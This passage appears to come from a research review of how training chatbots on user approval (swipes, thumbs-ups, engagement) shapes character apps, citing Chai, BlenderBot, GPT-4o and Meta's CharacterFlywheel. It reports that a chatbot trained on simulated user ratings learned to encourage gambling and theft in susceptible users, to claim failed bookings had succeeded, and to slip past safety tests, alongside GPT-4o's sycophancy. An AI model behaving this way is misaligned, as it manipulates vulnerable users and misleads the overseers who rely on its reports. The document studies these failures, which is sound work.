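People also reject replies for reasons that have little to do with emotion. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), another study of Character.AI users, sorts their complaints into categories that include spelling errors, lack of variety, ignored instructions and failures to understand. Kieserman and colleagues found people annoyed by forgetful, passive characters and by filters that cut a reply off at the climax of a scene. None of these researchers counted swipes, but their findings suggest that people make many swipes for these reasons.

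| Reason for swiping | What the kept reply teaches | Likely effect on emotional pull |
|---|---|---|
| The character broke role | Stay in role | Depends on the role |
| The character forgot a fact | Remember the story | None directly |
| A refusal or filter stopped the reply | Finish the scene | Upward, if the scene was romantic |
| The reply repeated itself | Vary the wording | Downward for stock phrases |
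| The reply was too short or too long | Match the user's preferred length | Small, though a long reply has more room for feeling |
| The user was curious | Very little | None on average |
| The user was steering a romance | More or less romance, as they wished | Either way |

This variety weakens the argument less than one might expect. Suppose that only one choice in five depends on feeling, and that intense replies win 70% of those and half of the rest. They then win 54% overall. With $\beta$ at 0.2, training on these choices still raises their share from 30% to 49%. Swipes over forgotten facts and bad spelling dilute the preference for emotion, but they would cancel it only if they fell more often on intense replies.

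Some users probably tire of the devices characters use to suggest strong feeling or suspense. In June 2024, Character.AI users complained to one another that their characters had become interchangeable. One of them, quoted in 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*, was sick of smirking, amusement, feigning and "a pang of". Another said her characters kept asking whether they could ask her a question, or announced that they were about to do something and never did it.

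The company denied making major changes, and the cause is unknown, but training on users' choices is one possibility. A reply containing the phrase "a pang of jealousy" might beat a flat one in thousands of separate comparisons, and each user would have been right to keep it. The trained model would then use the phrase everywhere, and a reward model given only the end of the conversation could not detect that it had already appeared dozens of times. Users would then keep swiping, and the new swipes would train the model to drop the phrase. The complaints suggest at least that people reject clumsy emotion, so swipes may favour well-written emotion over emotion in general.

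Users complain about both too much romance and too little. Some complained on Reddit that characters turned every story into a love affair, which spoiled their immersion. One wanted a character to fall in love with them slowly, but it proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others found flirtation disturbing in stories about parents and children. According to Kieserman and colleagues, however, users complained far more often that characters were not sexual enough. Sexual content is not the same as emotional pull, but the balance of complaints makes it harder to believe that users as a whole are swiping to get more restrained replies.

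### Emotion as part of the fiction

People read novels and watch films to feel something, and a character chat that moved no one would be a poor one. Users who keep the reply that moves them may be good judges of a scene. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, quotes teenagers who turned ideas from their chats into stories on Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. One minor who called themselves an author had a favourite character from their own book. Someone writing a tragedy needs a character's grief to be convincing, so training on these users' choices could make the chatbot a better co-author.

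A reply can be emotionally intense without making an emotional demand on the user. For example, a fictional captain can weep over his drowned brother without wanting anything from the user. A reward model that learned only to favour "more feeling" would reward both this grief and pleading directed at the user. Separating the two would take careful labelling.

For many characters, immersion cannot be separated from emotional pull, even in principle. Kieserman and colleagues also examined the written descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI. Of these descriptions, 63% set up an intimate relationship, and 18% included what the researchers called unhealthy attachment, with words such as "jealous" and "obsessive". When a user has chosen a jealous mafia boss, a possessive reply is the one that stays in character. Keeping it rewards both immersion and emotional pull,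 and asking the user could not establish how much each contributed.

Those descriptions offer some support for the idea that people favor what grips them emotionally. In a random sample of 1,000 characters, only 9% of descriptions included unhealthy attachment, half the rate among popular characters. Intimate relationships were also less common, at 51%. But choosing a character is more deliberate than choosing a reply. A person who searches for an obsessive boyfriend knows what they are getting, as does the reader of a dark romance. It is harder to justify a shared model learning possessiveness from chats with the mafia boss and carrying some of it over to the ship's captain, whose users never asked for it.

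Users' choices can also favor restraint. A user who wants a slow romance would presumably swipe past an early proposal and keep a reply in which the character merely blushes. Enough pairs like that would train a reward model to score restrained replies higher early in a love story. However, to detect how far the romance had progressed, the model would need more of the story as input than Chai's 2023 reward model received.

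### Do emotional replies win?

The closest published comparisons come from assistants, and their results conflict. Chatbot Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of chatbots' replies in its public votes. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, close to the 60% in the invented example. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some people had asked for insults. Positive tone still helped after a statistical model adjusted for each chatbot's general quality. The analysis is observational, so cheerful replies may also have been better in ways the statistical model didn't account for.

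Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HumT DumT* that, across five sets of preference data, people preferred replies with a less human-like tone. They measured tone by how much more likely a reply was, according to a language model, to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". This counts against the idea that people keep the more emotionally gripping reply, because a human-like tone went with warmth and social closeness in their data. A smaller study of users suggested that people disliked this tone because pleasantries made replies wordier and phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" seemed misleading from a machine. Someone chatting with a sea captain character has less reason to mind either, because they have agreed to pretend that he has feelings and don't need a quick answer.

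Both results could be true, since a reply can be enthusiastic without sounding like a particular person. Neither result is about emotional pull. The captain's plea not to be abandoned isn't cheerful, so it might count as negative under Chatbot Arena's labels.

Swipes may also show weaker preferences than public votes do. In the PRISM conversations, Kirk and colleagues found that two replies from the same model were more alike than replies from different models, and that people scored them closer together. A swipe usually compares two replies from one model. If a character is equally lovesick in both replies, the user's choice between them gives the reward model no information about lovesickness.

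None of the published datasets and studies named here compares the emotional content of the replies that character app users kept with that of the replies they rejected. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere. Until one appears, the 60% in the example is an assumption, and the true figure could be above or below half.

A company that stores both replies could test whether users tend to keep the more emotionally gripping one by having raters label several thousand pairs for emotional pull and other qualities, without telling them which reply the user had kept. A statistical model like Chatbot Arena's could then estimate how much emotional pull adds to a reply's chance of being kept when the other qualities are equal. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) provides a starting point for the labels. It sorts chatbots' responses to 368 emotional messages into those that reinforce companionship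 and those that maintain boundaries, and reports that the reinforcing kind was more common in all four models tested. Its signs of reinforcement include flattering agreement, attempts to keep the user talking, suggestions that the chatbot is better than human company, and claims to human feelings. Raters would have to drop or redefine the last of these for fiction, where characters are expected to express feelings.

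## Experiments on training chatbots from user approval, 2023 to 2026

Several teams have trained chatbots on real or simulated user approval and measured how the replies changed. None of them used swipes from a character app, so how well their results apply to such apps depends on how similar the signal, the users and the training method are.

### Selecting replies by what users did next

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a general-purpose chatbot, to American adults in August 2022. Visitors could rate its messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they agreed that Meta could release selected conversations for research, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues ignored these ratings and treated the user's next message as a judgement of the reply before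 it.

The researchers labelled 3.1 million replies in several ways. The simplest label counted a reply as good if the user answered it at all. Others required an answer of at least five words, or at least 20. The rest required an answer of at least five words that a separate program classified as positive or joyful. For each label, the researchers trained a reward model with about 355 million parameters, which then picked one of 20 replies from the chatbot. Chai used the same method, called best-of-N selection, in 2023.

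Crowdworkers compared the picked replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model checked 200 replies of each kind for unwanted traits. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the picked replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| What the reward model looked for | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (BlenderBot's usual reply) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
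| Nothing (the most probable of the 20) | +3 | 16% | 7% | 43% |
| Any answer | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| An answer of 5 words or more | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 5 words or more, positive or neutral | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Picking replies that were likely to get any answer did not improve the replies and apparently made them more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative reply may goad the user into responding once more. Picking replies that were likely to get joyful answers improved them and halved the controversial share. Picking for long answers produced the largest improvement, but the replies were also among the most unfriendly, perhaps because people write at length when something has annoyed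 them.

Some of these differences are small for samples of 200. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, which is 15 extra replies and a little under twice the standard error. The rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between the "any answer" and "joyful" labels is much stronger, because their rates of controversial replies were 16 percentage points apart, more than four times the standard error. The choice of signal therefore clearly mattered, but it is less certain that the worst signal made replies worse than no selection at all.

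Every reward model selected more replies with requests for information, but the share of these replies also rose by about ten percentage points when the researchers took the most probable reply without using any user signal. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that the reward models favored questions because they keep people talking.

Chai's continuation label, which counts a reply as good if the user keeps sending messages, closely resembles the "any answer" label. Chai reported that it made conversations longer, but not what kind of reply it favoured. BlenderBot's results suggest that it may have favoured provocative ones. A kept reply is also, by definition, one that the user answered. However, Pang and colleagues had only one reply to each message, so their labels can't distinguish a reply the user chose over others from one the user answered because it was the only one available.

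Their checks covered controversy, friendliness, sincerity and relevance, but not emotional pull. A captain who begs the stowaway to stay would probably pass as friendly. The crowdworkers were also outsiders who were instructed to favour "sensible, engaging, and friendly" replies, a poor standard for a villain. The joy label would suit fiction badly too, since a user moved by the death of the captain's brother may write a sad answer to an excellent scene. The researchers warn that avoiding controversy could keep a chatbot from discussing serious matters such as injustice.

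### Manipulation aimed at a few simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, went beyond selection and retrained the chatbot over several rounds, using feedback from simulated users. In most experiments, one copy of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, wrote the replies, and another copy played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

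In each round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the highest-rated sixteenth as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad, and trained the chatbot on both groups. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that needs only yes-or-no labels. The next round began with the retrained chatbot. They also tried training the chatbot to imitate only the best conversations, which corresponds to fine-tuning on kept replies. This produced similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

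There were four kinds of conversation. Users wanted a therapist's approval for a harmful habit such as gambling, asked whether to try something risky, sought agreement with their politics, or wanted to book a ticket. The booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see.

The chatbot began as a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, and nobody wrote manipulative examples for it. But its replies varied by chance, and the slightly more indulgent ones got higher ratings. Training made indulgent replies more common, so the next round included some that went further. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging people to drink, gamble and steal. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medicine from her pharmacy, and the chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to hide it. In the booking conversations,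 it claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then changed the mix of users so that as few as 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement. The profiles that the chatbot read described these users as gullible or dependent on their therapist. The trained chatbot encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else proper advice.

Such a small group can matter because a chatbot that can tell users apart doesn't have to treat them all the same way. The selection rule may also have increased the group's influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as good examples, so if the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings of all, they could supply almost a third of those examples. Training on every swipe would not give them that much extra weight unless they swiped far more than other people.

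The chatbot learned to distinguish susceptible users from the others even when their profiles differed only in favourite colour, and it did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. When the opening messages were identical and half the users were susceptible, it had to infer from the conversation which users were susceptible, and it made more mistakes. In that case, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. Character apps provide many such cues, including the persona a user has written, the character they chose and everything they have said so far.

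In one of the two safeguards they tested, Williams and colleagues mixed in data from two public safety collections, up to 75% of the total. The therapy chatbot stayed almost as harmful but scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Even without this safeguard, tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those from before training.

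The other safeguard was a second language model that judged each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. It often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations it stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on borderline cases. A character app could have the same problem. If a filter removed every reply in which the captain threatens to hurt himself, training could still favour replies in which he goes quiet and says he will be up all night.

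The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in some conversations, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, not how often real people give them. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and training became unstable when the researchers tried ten. They concede that some of the set-up is unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because a few vulnerable people would be enough to produce the effect.

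They also wrote that Chai's engagement training could have produced messages like those the Belgian man received before his death. This is possible, but the claim is based on a resemblance between the messages. Chai's 2023 reward model chose among four replies, which is a much weaker form of training than several rounds of KTO.

### What thumbs-up data did to GPT-4o

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 provided evidence from real users. The new version of its model, GPT-4o, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days and explained the failure in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the research term for a chatbot's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.)

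OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this signal, combined with other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

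Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an example with invented numbers shows how the combination could still favor flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.4 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.15. The frank reply stays ahead by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two, but all three together put it 0.05 behind. If the two kinds of reply were equally common before training, the amplification formula with a $\beta$ of 0.2 gives 88% frank replies without the changes and 44% with all three.

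The company had four chances to notice before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no deployment test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly aimed at direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

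OpenAI gave good test results more weight than the unease of a few testers. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. Such tests are poorly suited to catching a fault caused by training on approval, because a flattering model will probably do well in both the training and the tests. Chai also judged its models by votes and engagement, so it would have the same problem if its users rewarded emotional pull.

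The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the older model, a process that took about a day. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block a launch over personality problems even when A/B tests looked good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give detailed feedback.

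This is the best-known case of approval data apparently harming a major chatbot, but there is little evidence for the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It also gave no figures for the signal's weight or for how much sycophancy rose. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That post also describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, so the April signal may have been a new use of data that was already part of training.

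*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train chatbots for users' wellbeing, treats the episode as a sign that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. One company's account of one update can't show how often such rewards lead to sycophancy, and Williams and colleagues' simulations support the paper's view more directly.

A thumbs-up is more like a star rating than a swipe, because it judges a single reply and doesn't generate a new one. A user who enjoys flattery may give it a thumbs-up, but would swipe it away only if they hoped for something better. ChatGPT's users are also usually asking about the real world, where agreement can mislead them. In role-play, a fictional ship's captain can agree with a stowaway about the tides without harming anyone.

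### Training on complaints

Users who swipe past a reply don't say why, but people often explain in words what they disliked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used those explanations for training in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They had a language model sort users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user asked again with a correction or added detail. In another 4.8%, the user repeated the request with nothing new, which is roughly the typed equivalent of a reroll. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

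For each correction, the researchers had a small Llama model rewrite the faulty reply based on what the user had said. They paired each rewrite with the original, marked the rewrite as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs with a form of DPO. They also gave the model a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from past conversations. In a second method, a reward model given the same summary scored 64 candidate replies, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

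Jin and colleagues report that both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following, and that filtering out poor data was essential. After a correction for reply length, the second method won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test in which a language model judges replies to instructions. Training on simulated users' complaints about mathematical errors raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

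Training on user reactions doesn't have to make a chatbot worse. A user who writes "add some figures" has said what was missing, so the rewrite can supply it. A character app could learn something similar from users' edits, or from a message in which a user steps out of the story to remind a chatbot playing a ship's captain of the ship's name.

But the study is only loosely comparable to character apps. Of 5,000 users the researchers sampled, 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9% preferred casual, friendly ones, so they are an unlikely audience for role-play with fictional characters. To avoid training a Llama model on another company's output, the researchers also discarded ChatGPT's replies and had Llama write new ones, so a user's complaint may not fit the reply it is supposed to correct. The headline results measure how well the model did its tasks, not whether users grew attached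 to it.

### Whether liking, wanting and wellbeing moved together

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence here of how a chatbot might affect its users if training on approval made it seek a relationship with them. The researchers set the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to or subtracted from its internal activity.

The researchers produced the vector from about 16,000 artificial preference pairs. The pairs had the same form as swipe data, but the researchers had decided in advance that the relationship-seeking reply would always win, so the trial can't show whether real users' choices would push a chatbot in that direction.

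As liking for the warm versions faded, sadness at the end of conversations grew. The researchers also tracked other measures:

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 points better | The benefit shrank |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 points higher | No clear difference in trend reported |
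| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | 14.5 points higher | Settled after the first week |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference | Measured before and after |

On average, liking, wanting and wellbeing did not rise or fall together. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects over a month. It could still have missed serious harm to a few people.

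The growth in sadness is less convincing than the rest. Participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot for good. People may say they are sad at the end of almost any pleasant routine. However, the increase was somewhat steeper with warm versions, which the end of the study alone would not explain.

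Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. About 28% would have landed in this last group if liking and wanting had changed independently of each other, so the comparison between versions is better evidence than the 23% figure. There was one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version, which is suggestive but not strong evidence (one-sided p = 0.025). The result is firmer for a warm version combined with emotional topics, which produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with a cold version and political topics.

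Participants whom the researchers assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to debate British policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group that talked to the AI only once, the policy debaters had improved and the emotional talkers had stayed the same, so the emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies.

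The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants give up some extra time at the end to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Warm versions as a whole did not draw significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because the coldest version drew a surprising number. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for finishing each week, so their daily returns don't show whether attachment would bring people back to an app by choice.

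In tests outside the trial, sycophancy also rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers moved the steering from strongly cold to strongly warm, a wider range than they used with participants. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports the same link between warmth and sycophancy in models trained, rather than steered, to be warm. If users of a character app reward warmth, the model may therefore become more agreeable as well, even if nobody intended that.

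Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was not far below the level at which attachment had peaked in the trial. The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may be responsible, but companies changed much else about their models in those years, including the personalities they deliberately wrote for them.

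### Reading a policy from transcripts

Audits of companion apps study the finished product. Some have examined single moments, such as how a companion responds when the user says goodbye. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines longer conversations with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1, totaling about 47,000 turns. Users donated the Character.AI and Replika transcripts, and the GPT-4.1 transcripts came from a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot every week for four weeks.

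A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as inner distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The probability of reply type $a$ in state $s$ is

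$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the inferred long-run value of that type of reply. If advice has a value 0.7 higher than a question, advice is about twice as likely.

When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Character.AI's replies had no dominant type, though they validated feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1's. Replika mostly asked questions. When something external had upset them, Character.AI users with a stronger bond to their companion got 22 points more validation.

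Training on approval could have produced that last result by teaching the model to comfort the people most attached to it. But Chu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it did not pass their stricter statistical tests. It could also arise if attached users choose gentler characters or describe their troubles in ways that invite sympathy.

The inferred reward mostly restates how often each reply occurred. The researchers say they can't recover a company's training objective, and that their results describe how the systems respond but don't explain why. On conversations held back for testing, the method predicted replies about as well overall as simple counts did, but did better in rare situations.

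Many things besides swipes could have produced the Character.AI pattern. The donated transcripts involved 112 characters, whose descriptions the researchers couldn't see, and a mixture of stern and tender characters would make the model appear to have no dominant style. The underlying model, the company's hidden instructions and its safety filters also affect the replies. The sample was small too, with 98 Character.AI conversations from 47 people after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Removing that role-play excluded much of what people use the app for.

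The GPT-4.1 chatbot's behaviour changed over the four weeks in ways that could easily be mistaken for an effect of training. Its chance of asking a follow-up question when someone was in inner distress fell by about eight percentage points a week, and it set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often. It had a memory of earlier sessions, so the growing record of past conversations could have caused these changes without any retraining.

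Swipes could have shaped the Character.AI transcripts without entering a training set. A donated conversation presumably contains only the replies that the user kept. If someone swiped past three replies that gave advice and answered a fourth that offered sympathy, the transcript would show only the sympathetic one. An auditor would need the rejected replies to separate the user's choices from the model's habits. A company would have to train one copy of a model with swipes and another without, then compare what they write, to find out whether swipes had caused those habits.

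## Meta's tests of user signals for AI characters, 2024 to 2026

Meta has published controlled tests of its character chatbots. The company lets users of its apps Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger write and share AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of the model that plays these characters. Meta developed the first seven before it opened the product to the public on 29 July 2024, and tested the other eight on users by April 2025.

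Chai and Meta both wanted more engagement. Chai trained its reward models on what users did, whereas Meta paid people to compare replies and used their judgements as the main reward, because it found that a chatbot could too easily exploit models of user behaviour.

### One cycle of training

Nie and colleagues could not train the chatbot directly on engagement. Training requires calculating how each small change in the model affects its score, and no formula connects the model's parameters to whether someone opens Instagram the next day. They used a reward model instead, which scores each reply as soon as the chatbot has written it.

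Each cycle began with recent conversations. Engineers removed unsafe or identifying material, thinned out near-duplicates and adjusted the rest to meet quotas. Conversation openings had to make up at least 10% of the sample, and no single character could supply more than 3%, which kept one popular character from dominating the data. The published quotas include no similar cap for users, so someone who chats for hours with many characters could still have a large influence.

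Paid raters then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging one. Some raters chatted with the character themselves and judged each pair of replies during the chat. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. In a separate task, they gently challenged characters to see whether they would stay in role. Engineers filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to favour either for its own sake.

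The main reward model had 70 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as the one in most of Chai's 2023 tests. Both used the Bradley-Terry formula, but the larger model's input included the character's description and the conversation history. It could therefore learn that a possessive reply suits a jealous mafia boss but not a ship's captain. Chai's small model often received too little text to make that distinction.

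Engineers used the reward model twice. First, a chatbot wrote several replies to each sampled message, and the new version learned to imitate the highest-scoring reply if it passed a minimum score. Second, after a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, the new version wrote its own replies and learned from their scores through reinforcement learning. Meta then gave the new version to about 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, and compared the groups over seven days.

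### Breadth and depth

Meta judged the A/B tests by two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user engaged with the product, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity per user, counting only users who were active at all:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{active days}_i}{7} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

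Here $n$ is the number of users in the group and $S_i$ is user $i$'s total activity over the week, apparently the number of messages sent.

Suppose that, of four users, one chats every day in a week and sends 140 messages, one chats on two days and sends 20, and two never chat. Breadth is 32% and depth is 80 messages. If a new model drives away the second user, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 140, although nobody sends more messages. A gain in depth is therefore more convincing when breadth has not fallen.

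The table shows how both measures changed with each version after launch. It also shows win rates, which are how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Meta trained one reward model on real users' conversations and another on conversations with its testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
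| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions had positive results on both measures. Seven versions rose on each measure taken separately, but only six rose on both, and only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) rose on both by more than the margin of error. Part of version 13's gain in depth may be a recovery from the disappointing version 12. If Meta measured that gain against version 12, version 13 was about 16% ahead of version 11.

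Some of these gains came from pictures rather than better writing. Version 9 let users request pictures, and Nie and colleagues attribute the version's entire gain, a 1.7% rise in breadth, to this feature. In version 10 the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked, which was the main source of that version's gain in breadth.

Shorter replies may also have contributed. Version 13's replies averaged 43 tokens, down from 50 in version 12, and people can exchange more messages when each is quicker to read. But depth also rose by 18% with version 11, whose replies were longer than its predecessor's, so shorter replies can't be the whole explanation.

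### Five signals and their faults

Meta trained separate models, most of them with eight billion parameters, to predict what a user would do after reading a reply.

| Signal | What the model predicted | Use in the final method |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | The user writes again within ten minutes | Ranking candidate replies |
| Thumbs up | The user adds a thumbs-up emoji to the reply | Ranking candidate replies |
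| Love | The user adds a love emoji to the reply | None |
| Thumbs down | The user adds a thumbs-down emoji to the reply | None |
| Written feedback | The user writes a comment about the reply | None |

Nie and colleagues also name regenerating a reply as a sign of users' experience. But they list no model trained on this signal and report no results for it, so the study provides no direct evidence about swipes or rerolls.

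Two of the signals, continuing and thumbs up, looked promising at first. In a small study, the models for these signals ranked versions of the chatbot much as the raters' reward model did, and their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. However, active users did less with version 12, which makes the rise in scores less reassuring.

The timing of thumbs-up reactions biased the data against clarifying questions. If a user asks for help with a story and the character first asks what kind they want, the user seldom reacts to the question and gives the thumbs-up to the finished story instead. A model trained on these reactions learns to score long, concrete answers above useful questions, even when the question made the answer possible.

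Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters were thanking them or wishing them good night. The model could then learn to predict approval from the flattery common in farewells, even if flattery wasn't the reason for it. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT that OpenAI linked to thumbs ratings. A captain trained on such a score might thank the stowaway warmly in every scene, even when he is locking her up.

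Another fault, more directly relevant to emotional pull, is that the rate of positive signals differed a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 6% of replies in romances and 2% of replies to picture requests. A model could predict these rates well by recognising romance, without learning what makes one romantic reply better than another. If it scored romance higher, the chatbot could raise its score by making an adventure read like a romance, for example by having the captain flirt, whether or not the user wanted that. Nie and colleagues do not publish the actual rates, so it is unclear whether romance had the higher rate.

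The signal models also gave too much weight to earlier turns. If the stowaway has just written that she is having a wonderful time, a thumbs-up becomes more likely whatever the captain says next. As with impatient users at Chai, this doesn't necessarily change the ranking of the candidate replies, but a model that predicts thumbs-ups mostly from the user's mood has learned little about the replies.

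Using preference pairs from rerolls would reduce several of these faults. Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so the effects of the user's good mood, the farewell and the usual rate for romance would mostly cancel out. A reroll also comes straight after the reply it rejects. Meta's findings are therefore stronger evidence against yes-or-no labels than against swipes, although training on pairs would still reward a reply that turned the scene romantic if users kept it.

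Meta still used the models that predicted whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs up. Their scores helped choose which replies the next version should imitate. A faulty score can do less damage here than in reinforcement learning. User activity in the A/B tests also helped Meta decide which methods to keep.

### Version 12

In November 2024 Meta released version 12. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to the reward model for user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time according to the one for internal traffic. The results with real users supported the lower estimate, as breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

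Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. A reward model is most reliable on replies like those its raters compared. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score higher, which can lead it to unfamiliar replies that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the conversations get worse.

Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason not to use signal models in reinforcement learning, but they do not explain whether or how those models were used to train it. Both win rates in the table come from reward models trained on raters' comparisons. Version 12 is therefore a warning against optimizing too hard for any learned score, including one based on paid raters' comparisons.

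Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for that limit is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. A second kind of reward model, which compares two replies directly, put version 14's win rate at 64.0%. Version 11 had also passed 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 for version 14, but a single failure can't show where the limit should be.

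### Emojis the reward model could not see

Meta used emojis to test a common fix for unwanted habits in a model's replies, which is to correct the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the engineers deleted every emoji from a reply before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

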